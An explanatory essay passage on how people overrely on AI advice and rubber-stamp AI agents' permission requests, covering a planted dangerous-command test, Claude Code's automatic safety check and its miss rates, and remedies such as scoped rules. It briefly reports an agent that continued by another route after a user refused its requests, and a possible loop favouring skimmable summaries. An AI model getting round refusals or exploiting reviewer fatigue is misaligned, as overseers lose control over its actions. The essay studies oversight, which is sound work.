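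To find the overreliers quickly, the 2025 study planted puzzles with deliberately wrong recommendations. It randomly assigned 147 participants to one of four kinds of planted puzzle, either easy or hard, with the advice shown before or after a first answer. Easy puzzles with the advice shown afterwards worked best. Responses to two of them, which took about six minutes to reach on average, predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the more or less overreliant half, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be lower, because this was the best of the four kinds and only about a quarter of the participants saw it. The measure of overreliance also covered all the puzzles in the first ten minutes, apparently including the planted ones.

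A hospital can't safely plant wrong scores on real patients, so it would have to use practice cases, where staff may be more alert than usual. It would also need to repeat the test, since the researchers expect overreliance to vary within the same person by task and perhaps from day to day. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead adapted the system to each user's trust and reduced overreliance by selectively inserting forced pauses. Trust is an imperfect trigger, since someone may trust a system highly because it is usually right.

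The remaining trigger is the harm an error could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, because people can't approve every step of a long task. The illustration with k supports this, since slower decisions are justified when errors would do serious harm. But high stakes don't make an output more likely to be wrong, and they may not make people better at judging it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer, yet they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though the increase in deference was a trend and not a firm result.

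A designer also has to recognise the dangerous cases beforehand. A mistaken triage score of 5 could leave a very ill patient waiting longest, even though 5 may look like the least serious output on the screen.

### Requests that people stop reading

The first time a nurse has to write on a form which finding would change her mind, she has to think about it, but by the fiftieth time she knows which answers are accepted. Psychologists call this weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation.

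Repetition changes two terms in the rule for when checking is worthwhile. Each time a score turns out well, she lowers her estimate of p, the chance of an error, which may be reasonable if the system is accurate. Practice also lowers t, the effort of giving a token answer, which makes the check easier to skip whether or not the system is accurate.

Some of the best figures on this come from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Many ask the user's permission before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally did so by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

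Those rates don't establish overreliance, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a user who read every one carefully would approve just as many. The second post describes a more informative test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

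This fits habituation, but the post doesn't report randomly assigning testers to meet the dangerous command early or late. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. The early figure is more troubling than the decline, because about 83% of testers approved the command before the session had much time to wear them down. Most of the failure therefore needs another explanation. Testers may have brought the habit from other work, failed to understand the command, or cared less because the project wasn't theirs.

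Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. In the new "auto mode", a second AI model judges each risky action and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. It did worse in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In both posts, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

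Independent studies also find people approving requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identified the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do. More reasoning won't help if the user can't see what she is approving.

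*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own task while supervising an agent that produces plans and commands faster than she can read them, so she begins to approve them without paying attention. She also gets less practice at the work the agent does, which makes her less able to spot its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the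 less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

They add that the agent may then learn from her approvals. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make her even less likely to notice a fault.

The three steps don't have equally strong support. The permission figures are good evidence that people approve dangerous actions without noticing. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill relies mostly on users' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a potential loop, which they have not observed.

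One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent requires the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. People are adapting, but mostly by giving agents more control. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The rise need not reflect complacency, because experienced users may have learned what the agent does well, and the product has also improved.

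Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose require more reasoning. A user might record her own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Other remedies reduce the number of approval requests by defining what the agent may do alone, grouping related actions into one review or leaving routine checks to software. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotating staff between tasks and planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, though they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

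They have not tested these measures together. One main kind adds to the user's work by asking questions, while the other reduces it by cutting the number of approvals. Adding a question to each of a hundred approvals would give a tired user a hundred more things to dismiss, so the questions make sense only if the other measures first cut the approvals to a handful.

### Doing the reasoning before the rush

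The nurse can do some of her reasoning in advance. On a quiet afternoon, she and her colleagues could review past cases and agree that a doctor must see any patient on a beta blocker whom the AI scores 4 or 5. During a busy shift, she would only have to check the medicines list and follow the rule.

Software developers already use rules like this for agents. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which agents can, by default, edit files in the user's project without asking. Changes elsewhere in the user's files always need approval, because the agent might otherwise alter the settings that restrict it. Submitting a computing job also always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The designers reasoned once about which actions are dangerous, so users get fewer approval requests.

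People can also write rules carelessly. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Someone who writes a rule to escape a stream of requests is still deciding in a rush. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system called ConLeash, which offered users reusable permissions with clear limits. Users granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% without it, and the system could then approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking again. Even a well-made rule covers only the failures that someone foresaw, so the rule about beta blockers would not help a patient whose normal temperature was misleading for some other reason.

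People can also do their reasoning at the start of a task. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, not because they caught errors, so the 39% doesn't measure good judgement. But the difference suggests that people engage more with one question about the whole task than with many about its parts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the writing experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, questions about assumptions reduced overreliance at this stage. However, approving a plan protects the user only as far as the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

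A checklist leaves more to judge at the moment of decision than a rule does. It can remind the nurse to check the medicines and the patient's colour and breathing, but she still has to judge what they mean. It therefore suits cases where no fixed rule would be right. But three items at five seconds each take 15 seconds, about as long as deciding first added in the alien task. On a busy shift, ticking three boxes can also become as automatic as clicking "accept".

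A second reviewer takes still more time, and how much she helps depends on whether her mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. If two people each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 75% of the commands would get past both. Two tired people looking at the same uninformative request would probably miss more, since whatever misled one would often mislead the other.

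In the same test, the human testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automatic check. The check missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of these. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. For triage, a better second reviewer would be a doctor who examines the patient without seeing either the nurse's score or the AI's. A department can't spare a doctor for every patient, so it would still have to choose which patients the doctor sees.
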